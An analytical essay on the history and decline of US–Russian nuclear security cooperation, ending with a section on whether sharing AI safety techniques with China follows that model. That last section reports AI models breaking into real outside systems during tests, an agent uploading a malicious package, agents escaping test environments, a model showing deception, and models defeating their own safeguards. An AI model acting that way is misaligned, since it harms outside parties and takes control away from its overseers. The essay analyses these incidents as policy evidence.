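Some objections would remain even if the engineers trusted each other completely. If a country tests a bomb and then receives American help securing it, other governments may conclude that the penalty for going nuclear is mild. This concern mattered most for Pakistan, a new nuclear state. It hardly applied to the Soviet Union or China, which had established arsenals when the question of PALs came up. Even for Pakistan the concern can easily be exaggerated, because no government would build a bomb and accept sanctions just to receive help with locks.

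A more serious worry is that a country that feels safer may take more risks. If a government doubts its officers, it can keep its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles. Once it has locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and spread them around the country, where they are easier to steal and quicker to fire. The United States used locks in a similar way. Members of Congress had worried that NATO allies could take control of American weapons stationed in Europe, and locks made it easier to leave the weapons there. A lock has almost no downside on a weapon that is already in the field, but it could make things worse if the weapon would otherwise stay in pieces in a vault.

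Explaining a lock can also teach a rival how to defeat it. The rival would first need to get hold of an American weapon, which is unlikely, but PALs exist for exactly that situation. McNaughton's speech revealed very little that would help a thief. The risk grows with each detail disclosed about the circuits, and because a modern PAL is part of the warhead, those details may also reveal something about the warhead's design. Negative guidance would reduce this risk but not remove it.

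Officials also have to consider what sharing might do to their careers. They get no credit for preventing an accident, but opponents can accuse them of helping an enemy if anything leaks or seems to have leaked. According to Johnston and colleagues, the organizers of the Chinese exchange knew from the start that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme or the careers of its scientists. Their precautions did not protect them, because the Cox committee did not need to show that the exchange had leaked anything.

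### Was it trust, or something else?

Ding's theory rests on four cases and on interviews with people involved. With only four cases, it is hard to separate one cause from another, especially since both successes involve Moscow and both refusals involve other countries.

The Soviet collapse is the most obvious alternative explanation. It gave Washington an urgent reason to help and left Russian laboratories desperate for money, so it probably accounts for a good deal of the cooperation with Russia. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex but did not find it. But the collapse cannot explain why American officials described PALs to the Soviets in 1962–63. If American alarm were enough, Pakistan would have received the locks soon after 2001.

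Legal restrictions explain less of the difference. American secrecy law applied to sharing with both Russia and China, and the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states. Only Pakistan was in a different legal position, because the treaty does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state.

Politics is a stronger alternative explanation, and Hecker's account supports it further. In Ding's theory, American and Chinese engineers had too little shared history to pass on a complex device. Hecker describes contacts between Los Alamos and Chinese weapons scientists going back to around 1980. These were mostly tours and lectures, and when the Chinese proposed joint research in 1994, Washington would not allow it. Ding may well be right that trust comes from working together, but American and Chinese engineers lacked that experience partly because American officials had ruled it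 out. A government that wants to be able to share a complex safety device one day may first have to allow years of joint research that seems unrelated.

Differences in how much each partner already knew could also explain the four cases, without any reference to trust. A rival that knows less can gain more from any conversation about warheads, including one about locks. The Russians were already the Americans' equals in warhead science. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and Hecker acknowledges that China would have had more to learn. Pakistan had much less experience than China.

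Ding's point about complexity has better support, because it holds within single countries. China got help with vaults and sensors, and Pakistan got goggles and detectors, but neither got PALs. In each country, the gap in knowledge and the politics were much the same for both kinds of help. However, the most complex devices also tend to be the most secret. A modern PAL, unlike a fence, is part of a nuclear weapon, and officials could have refused to share PALs for that reason alone.

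Hecker and his colleagues suggested in their 1994 paper that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had started working together only in 1992, more than 30 years after the Soviet Union stopped helping China build a bomb. Nobody has confirmed the suggestion, but if it is right, the two countries shared a complex device after very little recent contact, which would count against Ding's theory. Russian publications describe extensive joint work with China on the science behind nuclear weapons, but Hecker found little in them about safety or security.

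## How the cooperation declined and ended

Years of joint work made it easier for American and Russian engineers to discuss warheads, but did not prevent the cooperation from ending. Staff at the two countries' laboratories knew each other far better in 1999 than in 1994, yet by 1999 work at Russia's most secret sites had stalled. Work picked up again after 2005, and many of the remaining sites were secured. Then one agreement after another lapsed, and by the end of 2016 Russia had ended or suspended nearly all the joint work on its territory.

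### Headquarters takes over

Most of the senior officials who had protected the lab-to-lab programme left the US government around the start of President Clinton's second term in January 1997. Mid-level Energy Department officials then merged it with the government-to-government programme and took over the negotiations with Russia. Talmadge thinks the cooperation faltered mainly because officials tightened their control, first in Washington and then in Moscow.

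The officials had reasons to want more control. Material security now cost more than $100 million a year, and the department had to answer to Congress for the money. The laboratories had picked buildings one at a time, with no overall order of priority. Some American scientists had chosen projects to build goodwill, or had promoted their own laboratory's products. Officials also feared that one damning audit could end the whole programme. A laboratory official told Talmadge that a serious problem at one laboratory brought harsh remedies on all of them.

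In 1998 the department wrote standards for every site and sent a Technical Survey Team to check projects against them. Bunn thinks the programme probably needed both. But the department did not consult any Russians about the standards and kept the text secret from them. It also applied the standards to projects already under way and cancelled contracts that broke them. Hecker said that within about two years the laboratories went from planning the programme to just carrying it out.

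Russia was also tightening control. Mikhailov, who had defended the cooperation in Moscow, resigned in 1998 amid accusations of corruption. Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB that year and was president by 2000. Former FSB officers took senior posts at Minatom, and Americans who had visited many times now waited six weeks for a visa. The laboratories had included the FSB in their early planning, but it had no part in the new formal negotiations, so its officers had less reason to accept the results.

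### The access demand of 1999

American officials wanted to inspect what they had paid for, but at the most secret buildings the laboratories had settled for "assurances" such as photographs and signed certificates. In the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom agreed in writing to use such assurances at Russia's four plants for assembling and dismantling warheads.

The Technical Survey Team objected that it could not judge the work without seeing it. An internal department report warned in 1999 that without physical access, the department had less assurance that Russian staff were using and maintaining the equipment. The report listed other ways to check, including operating data and talks with site staff, but officials expected trouble from Congress. In September 1999 the department demanded access to any site where it was to sign a new contract.

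A month later the two governments signed an agreement they had negotiated that summer, which explicitly accepted assurances where Russian law barred Americans. The department still refused new contracts at the two weapons design laboratories and the four warhead plants. Bunn calls this a blunder and a betrayal of the Russian experts who had told their own security officials that the Americans were reliable partners. The refusal also strengthened the FSB's belief that the Americans had really come to gather intelligence.

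The demand was reasonable in itself, because it guarded against paying for equipment that would sit idle, and the Pentagon would soon lose money on the heptyl plant, where it could not inspect the fuel tanks. But at the warhead plants the only choice was between unverified upgrades and none, and refusing the unverified ones left tons of bomb material less well protected. In early 2006, the only American-funded improvement installed at those plants was still a set of exit detectors from the earlier lab-to-lab cooperation.

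A new agreement in the autumn of 2001 let Russia vet a list of American visitors in advance and limit the number and length of their visits. Americans then gained access, one by one, to nearly all the major buildings with bomb material outside the warhead plants. The Pentagon had similar trouble at warhead depots. Scores of sets of its security equipment sat unused in Russian warehouses for years while the two sides argued over access and who would pay to install them.

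The trains that carried warheads to storage or dismantlement posed a harder problem because their destinations were secret. Negotiators devised "trusted agents", Russians with Russian security clearances who worked for American contractors. These agents would ride the trains and certify that the warheads had reached the right place. The arrangement stopped when the two governments disagreed over whether American money had also paid to move warheads still in service.

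Language added to the suspicion. Translators use "access" for two Russian words. *Dopusk* is permission to see a specific item or piece of information, while *dostup* is broader and can mean visiting a whole facility. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*, written by a joint American and Russian committee in 2005, notes that Russian officials sometimes feared the Americans wanted more access than they did. The committee recommended that Americans ask for as little access as possible and say exactly why they needed it.

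### Taxes and certificates

The United States would not let Russia tax its aid. Russia granted exemptions, but a government commission first had to recognize each project as aid. The commission then insisted on a separate certificate for each purchase that would otherwise carry value-added tax, including monthly telephone and electricity bills. Suppliers had little incentive to accept the certificates because they then had to file burdensome reports. The two governments had nearly finished negotiating a tax agreement by 2005. Taxes slowed the work, but neither government's security was at stake.

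Since 1991, Congress had allowed aid only if the president certified, among other things, that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. President Clinton certified this every year, but President George W. Bush refused because his administration suspected secret activity at Russian biological facilities and doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons. His refusal delayed projects for months, including security improvements for warheads, until Congress let him waive the requirement temporarily.

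These doubts about Russian compliance may have been justified, but delaying work to secure warheads was a poor response. The delay did nothing to uncover hidden chemical weapons, and it left Americans exposed to the theft of a nuclear warhead. In February 2005 Senator Lugar, who had defended the original conditions in 1991, introduced a bill to repeal them.

### Who would pay for an accident

Liability caused longer delays, because both governments had a reasonable case. If an American company installed equipment at a Russian plutonium plant, and a faulty wire started a fire that spread plutonium over a nearby town, thousands of people could sue for illness and lost property. Their claims might be many times what the company had earned from the contract, and could bankrupt it. The company would want someone else to accept liability before it sent engineers to Russia.

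The 1992 umbrella agreement gave American companies that protection. Russia signed it when it badly needed help, and accepted nearly all liability for accidents. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia was liable for nuclear accidents at its facilities even if someone had caused them deliberately. The Russian parliament had still not ratified the agreement in 2005, so American companies also could not be sure that a Russian court would honour it.

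Two 1998 agreements gave Americans less protection from liability than the 1992 umbrella agreement. One covered the Nuclear Cities Initiative, and the other research on turning weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses* explains that the plutonium agreement omitted the umbrella terms because it did not involve building anything. When both agreements expired in 2003, the United States would renew them only if Russia accepted liability terms like those of 1992, but Russia refused to accept blanket responsibility again.

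The demand looked prudent to the Americans because the work was shifting from research to building industrial plants that would handle tons of plutonium, where an accident could be much worse. For the Russians, it meant making their own taxpayers pay for damage that a foreign company might have caused carelessly or deliberately. Russia also needed the money less desperately than it had in 1992.

The dispute did not stop all the work at once. Bellona reported in 2003 that the research agreement received a provisional three-month extension, with officials judging new projects case by case. The Nuclear Cities Initiative could finish projects already under way, according to another Arms Control Association report, but American officials contradicted one another about which plutonium work could continue.

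The liability dispute did the most damage to a larger plutonium agreement that the two countries had signed in 2000. Each had promised to convert 34 tons of weapons plutonium into forms unusable in bombs. The two countries' combined plutonium was enough for more than 16,000 weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Signing of U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Liability Protocol* (2006). Digges (2006), a journalist writing for Bellona, reports that the dispute had blocked progress since September 2003.

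Negotiators settled the terms by the end of 2005 and signed them on 15 September 2006. The official text, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1*, shows that neither the agreement nor its liability protocol entered into force until 13 July 2011. Besides liability, Digges mentions two other obstacles, a lack of money from Congress and Russian changes of mind about how to use the plutonium. Resolving the liability dispute therefore did not save the programme, and the dispute had taken up the years when relations were still good enough to start it.

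The joint committee of the academies recommended a more lasting solution, an international treaty called the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Under it, victims bring all claims against the plant's operator, in the courts of the country where the accident happened. In the example of the fire, the Russian plant would have to pay even if the American company's wire was faulty. The company would be protected from ruin without a special exemption, and a Russian company working in the United States would have the same protection. This would have removed much of the humiliation from the dispute. But Russia would also have needed a domestic law covering its defence sites, and the projects could not be delayed until it passed one.

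### What Bratislava completed

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added hundreds of millions of dollars for nuclear security abroad, and the Energy Department set 2008 as its target for finishing security upgrades at the Russian nuclear material sites. The money alone did little to speed up the work; in the next two years, the programme finished upgrades for only about as much material as in the two years before.

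Russia had its own reasons for alarm. The commander of the force guarding its warheads confirmed that terrorist groups had twice scouted secret storage sites. In October 2002 about 40 armed attackers seized a Moscow theatre, and a Russian state newspaper reported that they had considered attacking the Kurchatov Institute instead. In September 2004 a large armed group attacked a school in Beslan. That year the United States gave the security chiefs of Russia's weapons complex a tour of the outer defences of Pantex, its plant for assembling and dismantling warheads. The visit followed the same principle of equal exchange that had opened Mayak ten years earlier.

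At their February 2005 meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, Bush and Putin put the US energy secretary and the head of Rosatom in charge of a group that had to track progress regularly. By June the group had a joint plan to complete the security upgrades by the end of 2008, and Russia had offered access to many more warhead sites. The old disputes over liability and access remained, but officials now had to explain delays to their presidents.

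By the end of September 2005, basic upgrades such as exit detectors and steel doors covered 75 percent of the buildings with potential bomb material in the former Soviet Union, but only 49 percent of the material. Complete modern systems covered 54 percent of the buildings and 29 percent of the material. Most of the remaining material was in the large weapons plants, which were probably better guarded than the institutes to begin with.

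By April 2007 the work had reached about three-quarters of the Russian sites of concern, according to NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that ran it (NNSA, 2007). These included all 50 navy sites, 11 Strategic Rocket Forces sites, and more than 175 buildings in the nuclear complex. NNSA put its spending in Russia since 1993 at about $1.6 billion and expected to finish the other sites by 2008. The three-quarters figure counts sites, so it does not measure the share of material secured. Expatica's *US, Russia extend nuclear security pact* later gave the scope of the agreement as 73 Russian warhead sites and 37 material sites.

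The two governments extended the umbrella agreement for another seven years in June 2006, according to the White House's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Agreement with Russia Extended* (2006). Horner and Collina, in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, mention reports that Russian concerns over liability had nearly prevented the deal.

### How WSSX lapsed

The warhead exchange, WSSX, ended during this revival. 2005 is a better date for its end than 2007, which some accounts give. The agreement took effect in June 1995 and the two governments renewed it in 2000, so its second five-year term ended in 2005, the year that Hecker and PONARS Eurasia both give. The confusion may have arisen because negotiators kept discussing a new version until 2008 and Sandia finished its last projects only in 2009.

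PONARS Eurasia says that Russia chose not to extend WSSX, but Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 remembers Russia supporting an extension. By her account, the Americans proposed two extra documents in 2006, on intellectual property and liability, and the legal discussions dragged on without producing a basis for new contracts. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, suggested a separate agreement on basic and applied research instead. Both accounts could be true if Russia wanted to continue but did not accept the terms offered.

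Robert Huelskamp of Sandia says that the two defence ministries' support for the programme also began to weaken in 2000, and that much of its work no longer involved any exchange. Rodion Voznyuk of Chelyabinsk-70 attributes the decline to new work on verifying dismantlement, because specialists could not keep it general for long and the Russian authorities rejected anything specific. In 2003 politicians told the Russian side not to sign new contracts. Vorontsova says that projects to create civilian jobs also worried Rosatom. She thinks that, judged by its 1990s aims, WSSX had run its course, but that it had shown two countries could cooperate on sensitive matters without being political friends.

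### One agreement after another

Russia next objected to the umbrella agreement, announcing that it was "not consistent with our ideas" about how cooperation should work, according to the Arms Control Association. During the months of negotiation that followed, programme managers delayed or halted many projects. On 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower replacement.

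The new protocol continued work on securing nuclear material and converting research reactors to uranium unsuitable for bombs. Russia took over the cost of destroying its own missiles and chemical weapons, and its defence ministry no longer took part. Russia also won the argument about liability. If it believed an American contractor had caused damage, the two sides had 90 days to reach an understanding, after which Russia could go to court.

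A State Department official described the result as "more of an equal partnership". Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, thought Russia had decided the modest sums were not worth having foreigners at its most sensitive military sites. In September 2013 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear research that could have renewed cooperation between the laboratories.

From February 2014, during the Ukraine crisis, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. Hecker writes that neither government would trade one kind of cooperation for the other. Washington was willing to continue security work but withheld cooperation on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted the science and energy work but had lost interest in security projects at its own sites.

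Late in 2014 Russia refused further joint security work at those sites, and officials held a ceremony outside Sarov, the former Arzamas-16, to mark the end of the material security agreement. According to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015), Rosatom blamed the Energy Department for cancelling visits earlier in 2014 and said such cooperation should not depend on changes in the political environment.

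| Date | Agreement or institution | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | WSSX | Lapsed |
| June 2013 | Nunn–Lugar umbrella agreement | Expired, with a narrower protocol in its place |
| End of 2014 | Material security agreement of 1999 | Ended |
| July 2015 | Moscow office of the International Science and Technology Center | Closure announced; secretariat moved to Kazakhstan |
| October 2016 | Plutonium agreement of 2000 and research agreement of 2013 | Russia suspended both |
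| October 2025 | Plutonium agreement of 2000 | Russia withdrew |
| February 2026 | New START | Expired |

In October 2016 Putin suspended the plutonium agreement by decree, citing unfriendly American actions and American failure to carry out the deal. The second complaint had some basis. The United States had promised to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, but the plant for doing so was far over budget, and the Obama administration now wanted to dilute the plutonium and bury it. Putin objected that the Americans could dig it up again. The suspension was also a protest against American sanctions. Two days later Russia suspended the research agreement as well. In October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the plutonium agreement.

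New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, lasted a little longer. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but did not withdraw (The Moscow Times, 2026). In September 2025 he offered to extend the treaty for a year if the United States did the same (Exchange Monitor). The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* urged Washington to accept and to add ways of checking compliance. But the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts it as the eighth such agreement since 1972 and notes that the governments had prepared no binding successor. The Trump administration said it wanted arms control that included China.

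### The navy as a test

The work slowed between 1997 and 2001, revived, and then ended in stages, so a single cause is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The Russian navy's programme is the best test of what caused the slowdown, because it continued under the same presidents and security service while others stalled.

In 1995 the Russian navy asked the Kurchatov Institute, which designed its reactors, to act as its go-between with the Americans. Four specialists from four American laboratories formed the US team, and the Russians insisted on keeping the same people. Work began in May 1996 at Site 49, a base near Severomorsk with Russia's largest store of fresh naval reactor fuel. Russian experts designed and installed the systems, mostly with Russian equipment. They typically finished a site within 18 to 24 months of the first American visit.

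By January 2001 the programme had started work at every naval site with bomb material. Talmadge cites GAO's figures for the buildings that American teams could not enter at that time:

| Type of site | Share of buildings without American access |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 73 percent |
| Civilian sites | 12 percent |
| Naval fuel sites | 0 percent |

The navy then asked for help with its warheads, and by 2001 work had begun at 41 of its 42 weapon sites. The naval programme was cheap, receiving less than a tenth of the nearly half a billion dollars the US government spent on nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999.

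This record is strong evidence that the two countries did not simply do the easy tasks first. Naval warhead sites were among the most sensitive places in Russia, and the lab-to-lab programme had also begun with the weapons design laboratories. Ease still mattered a little. Reactor fuel comes in solid pieces, which are easier to count than the powders and liquids in a plutonium plant, and Russia never opened its warhead assembly plants. But difficulty alone cannot explain why work stopped at the design laboratories, where Americans and Russians had already found a way to do it.

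Putin's rise and worsening US–Russian relations don't fully explain the slowdown either, since cooperation with the navy continued through both. Talmadge attributes this to the scientists' independence. The programme was too small to attract much attention from headquarters, and a powerful American senator defended the laboratory that led it. On the Russian side, Admiral Nikolai Yurasov smoothed relations with the FSB.

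Talmadge's comparison is persuasive, but the navy differed from Minatom in more than its freedom from American managers. It also had a strong commander behind the project, a trusted Russian institute lobbying in Moscow, and the embarrassment of two known thefts. Talmadge dismisses the thefts as a cause because other sites had suffered them without becoming more cooperative. But Minatom had publicly denied having a problem, whereas a military prosecutor had openly mocked the navy's security, and an institution that has to admit a failure may welcome help more readily.

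The years after Bratislava also complicate Talmadge's argument. In March 2005 she warned that securing the rest of the material would take another 13 years at the current pace. Two years later NNSA expected to finish by 2008, although the laboratories had not regained their old independence. Officials still ran the programme, but pressure from two presidents had sped it up. This fits better with Bunn's view that scientists can make progress from below and presidents from above, but mid-level officials negotiating with each other rarely do. Talmadge had also stressed the need for political support at the top, so the revival is evidence against her emphasis more than against her argument as a whole.

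### Why Russia let the agreements end

The naval comparison explains little about the later endings, because the American work at navy sites was complete by 2007. Russia's recovery explains more. Bunn sums up the new Russian attitude as "We're not on our knees anymore." Workers at nuclear sites were now paid on time, and the government had a budget surplus. Russia could do without the American money, so it no longer had to accept the audits and one-sided liability that came with it.

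Russian participants describe the change less bluntly. Yuri Barmakov of the Automation Institute says that as the institute's finances improved, its interest shifted from contracts to scientific problems. By then, in the early 2000s, the American laboratories were doing less with it. Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's former deputy, had warned that cooperation that benefited only one side would arouse suspicion. Vorontsova says the unequal financial contributions were a constant threat to the relationship. As such partners grew richer, they had reason to change the terms of the cooperation but not necessarily to leave it.

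Russian suspicion of American spying persisted throughout the cooperation. It was at least as strong in 1992, when Primakov warned Yeltsin about American motives, as it was later, but the FSB gained more power to act on it. Some Americans also strengthened the FSB's case. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia says that companies and former officials exploited the Russian work for personal gain, and that "nuclear tourism" and broken commitments hardened the FSB's attitude.

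American decisions further harmed the cooperation. Washington would not release fast computers that Russia had expected, and its 1999 demand for access overturned a written agreement. These disappointments hurt the people in Russia who most wanted the work to continue. They only partly explain the decline, since Russia still opened dozens of warhead sites after 2005. Russia had also disappointed its American partners, as the heptyl affair showed.

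Most of the decline came before the Ukraine crisis. WSSX had lapsed nine years earlier, Russia had been planning to leave the science centre since 2010, and the umbrella agreement expired eight months before the crisis began. But the crisis stopped the security work that the 2013 protocol had preserved and froze the new research agreement. Without the crisis, a smaller partnership between the laboratories might well have survived.

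### The sites after the Americans left

The Russian financial crisis of 1998 had shown how quickly new equipment could become useless. Unpaid guards left their posts to look for food, and some alarm systems lost power because sites had not paid the electricity bill. The Energy Department sent winter uniforms and backup generators. It then began to train Russian staff, help write and enforce security regulations, and plan for Russia to take over paying for maintenance, which Bunn estimated might eventually cost the country hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

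In 2005 the commander of the interior troops in the Moscow district said that only seven of the district's critical guarded facilities had adequately maintained security systems, while 39 had serious shortcomings. A leading Russian expert estimated that nuclear security received about 30 percent of the money it needed. Reports also described guards patrolling without ammunition and staff propping open security doors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, many American technicians who worked on the upgrades in those years doubted Moscow's commitment to nuclear security.

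Those reports date from before the programme finished its work. By 2013 Russia could afford much more, but it was unclear whether it would choose to pay. Many Russian officials thought the risk of nuclear terrorism was minimal, and a site manager who believes that has little reason to replace a worn-out camera. A Republican congressional staff member told Horner and Collina that he did not expect Russia to match American standards but hoped its own would be good enough. In early 2015 an American official told Roll Call that maintenance was still a concern, as it was at American sites, but she gave no evidence that Russia was neglecting the equipment.

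Outsiders have learned little about the sites since then, because their visits have stopped. Russian managers can still check the sites themselves. By 2005 the Americans had helped install cameras and other sensors at five Russian sites, with three more planned, so that managers and government officials could see whether staff were following the rules. No public evidence shows whether those cameras still work.

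Hecker wrote in 2016 that nobody had stolen a Russian nuclear weapon and that losses of material had been minimal. The absence of known thefts is better evidence than it was in the early 1990s, because a site with the new equipment should discover a missing container if it has kept the equipment working. But a Russian official who found one missing would no longer have American colleagues working beside him and would have strong reasons to conceal the loss.

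## Whether losing control of AI is a comparable shared threat

A few years after Russia closed its nuclear sites to American visitors, people in Washington began to cite the earlier cooperation as a model for AI. Jason Matheny, who later led the research institute RAND, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", named after the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. He also sat on the US National Security Commission on AI, which drew on the nuclear precedent in its 2021 final report. The commission urged Washington to seek promises from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of a nuclear weapon.

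Others have since made the comparison more directly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer, as it did when it described PALs to the Soviets. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* called for the two countries to share AI research so that humans keep control of the technology, though it did not base its argument on nuclear history.

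### What a lock can and cannot do

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot correct or stop. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The models went against their developers' intentions, but people could still stop them, so this was not a full loss of control.

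If a criminal uses a model to attack a power station, the problem is usually called misuse. It differs from loss of control because the model is doing what its user wants.

PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, are a better match for misuse than for loss of control. An AI version could stop a thief from running a stolen model. It could also require a human to approve certain actions before the model takes them, which comes closer to preventing loss of control. But a model, unlike a warhead, might try to defeat its own lock. The lock would be part of a computer system, and the models in Anthropic's incidents were good at breaking into computer systems.

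Nuclear theft is an even looser parallel. A detector at the door could have caught the thief at Luch, and guards could protect uranium without knowing how a warhead worked. Loss of control starts inside the developer's system, possibly during authorized work, so a safeguard has to shape or monitor the model itself. A foreign adviser helping with that may get much closer to the developer's secrets than one helping to build a fence.

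*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and comes largely from private developers, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that these differences can be instructive, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to split the argument for helping a rival into parts and test each one.

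### The argument in five premises

The case for giving a rival safety technology, whether a steel door or an alignment technique, depends on five claims:

1. The rival's failure would harm us.
2. The rival cannot or will not prevent the failure alone.
3. We hold a technique that works.
4. Handing it over removes more danger than it adds to the rival's power.
5. The rival will accept the technique and use it.

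In 1991 senators argued mainly about cost, Soviet promises and whether Moscow should pay instead. They hardly discussed whether the technology worked, because engineers already knew how to guard a storage site or cut up a missile. Whether the technology works is one of the hardest questions for AI.

### Would a failure in China reach the United States?

Everyone in 1991 knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and even Senator Wallop, a critic of Nunn–Lugar, accepted that Americans had an interest in reducing the danger. But they didn't know how likely the Soviet Union was to lose a weapon.

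The uncertainty is greater with AI, because the harm itself is uncertain. A failure in a Chinese laboratory could plausibly reach Americans, since software crosses borders in seconds without having to get past guards and customs officers, as uranium does. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which people in any country can download code. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and breaching other systems.

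These incidents are evidence that AI could do damage on the scale of a serious cyberattack, but they are much weaker evidence for the worst outcome, in which humans permanently lose control and may not survive. An escaped model would also need powerful enough hardware to run on. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A copy would have to take over data-centre equipment or find someone willing to host it, which makes escape harder but not impossible.

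The first premise therefore holds, though the size of the danger is less certain than it was in 1991. A government can want a rival's AI agents kept out of its hospitals and power stations without accepting the most extreme forecasts.

### A rival that is not poor

Russia in the early 1990s could not pay its guards or finish dismantling its weapons quickly, whereas China has money, engineers and strong AI models of its own. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese survey of the AI race, Zhou (周, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, and concludes that the gap with the United States is still narrowing.

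Chinese safety research is also growing. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. A count of papers measures effort and is weak evidence of whether the methods work, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is waiting for others to solve the problem.

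Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a better reason to think China cannot solve the problem alone. He writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Technical safety research is more established in the United States, but he thinks future breakthroughs may just as well come from China. China also has more experience regulating AI, including through mandatory registration and testing. If neither country has the answer, Nunn–Lugar's one-way assistance is a poor model, and the warhead exchange, to which Russian engineers also brought their own designs, is a closer one.

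China might also be able to prevent a failure but choose not to slow down to do so. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a very plain idea. Chinese companies seem to him to take human-level AI seriously now, but not yet AI far beyond it. If he is right, some of them may be underestimating the risk of losing control. Leading American companies are racing too.

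An opponent of sharing can reply that China's researchers will discover most safety techniques for themselves. RAND accepts that this is likely, but warns that a lead of even a few months could be valuable if AI progress speeds up. Those months are also a reason to share, because China would be running more powerful models without the safeguard. Senator Lugar's case for American money in 1991 also rested on saving time, though he expected to save years. Sharing AI safety techniques would probably save less time, but more could go wrong during it.

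Secrecy may not preserve the lead for long either. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. Ord expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under equally tight security, leaving rival teams close behind.

### Fences were proven

Engineers understood the equipment that American laboratories offered for securing Building 116 in Moscow. Anyone could test the exit detector by carrying a sample of uranium through it and seeing whether the alarm sounded. The upgrades had gaps, but the designers knew what those gaps were.

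Alignment techniques are much less mature. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

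In this episode, OpenAI's training had not produced a model that reliably did what the company intended, so the company could not have offered a rival a complete fix. But its tests caught the problem before release, and a test that finds a dangerous fault is useful even when nobody can yet repair it. Anthropic's incidents are less reassuring about testing, because the models did their damage during the tests.

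A partial safeguard can still be worth sharing, but a technique that works on today's models may not work on a more capable one, or on a Chinese model trained differently. A uranium container, by contrast, does not get better at evading sensors. A developer that relies on a borrowed technique may also become falsely confident and watch its model less closely.

The claim "we hold a technique that works" was true of nuclear material security in 1994 but is only partly true of AI alignment in late 2026. It is easier to defend for methods of finding failures than for methods of preventing them.

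### Weighing safety against power

Better padlocks did not make Russian warheads more powerful, so Nunn–Lugar's critics had to argue indirectly that the aid would free up money for new weapons. The objection to sharing alignment techniques is more direct, because the techniques themselves may improve a rival's product.

RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to make a model respect freedom and equality or follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Customers and generals both prefer a model that follows instructions. China is also a much closer competitor than Russia was in the 1990s, so a small gain could matter more.

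Sheehan says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, though the numbers are only illustrative. No one can measure safety and capability in the same units, and a 2 percent gain in designing computer chips may matter more than a 20 percent gain in writing advertisements.

Safer technology can also encourage bolder use. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, and recalls the fear that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer serious failures per use of AI in a critical role, such as running a power grid, then putting AI into a third more such roles would leave China with as many failures as before. Putting it into 50 percent more would raise the total by 12.5 percent.

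Nobody has measured how strongly better control speeds up deployment. The effect would be small if Chinese companies would deploy their models anyway, and competition gives them a strong reason to. It would be larger in the military, where commanders may hold back a system because they do not trust it. An American official could therefore reasonably support sharing a technique for testing commercial models but oppose sharing one that makes autonomous weapons more reliable.
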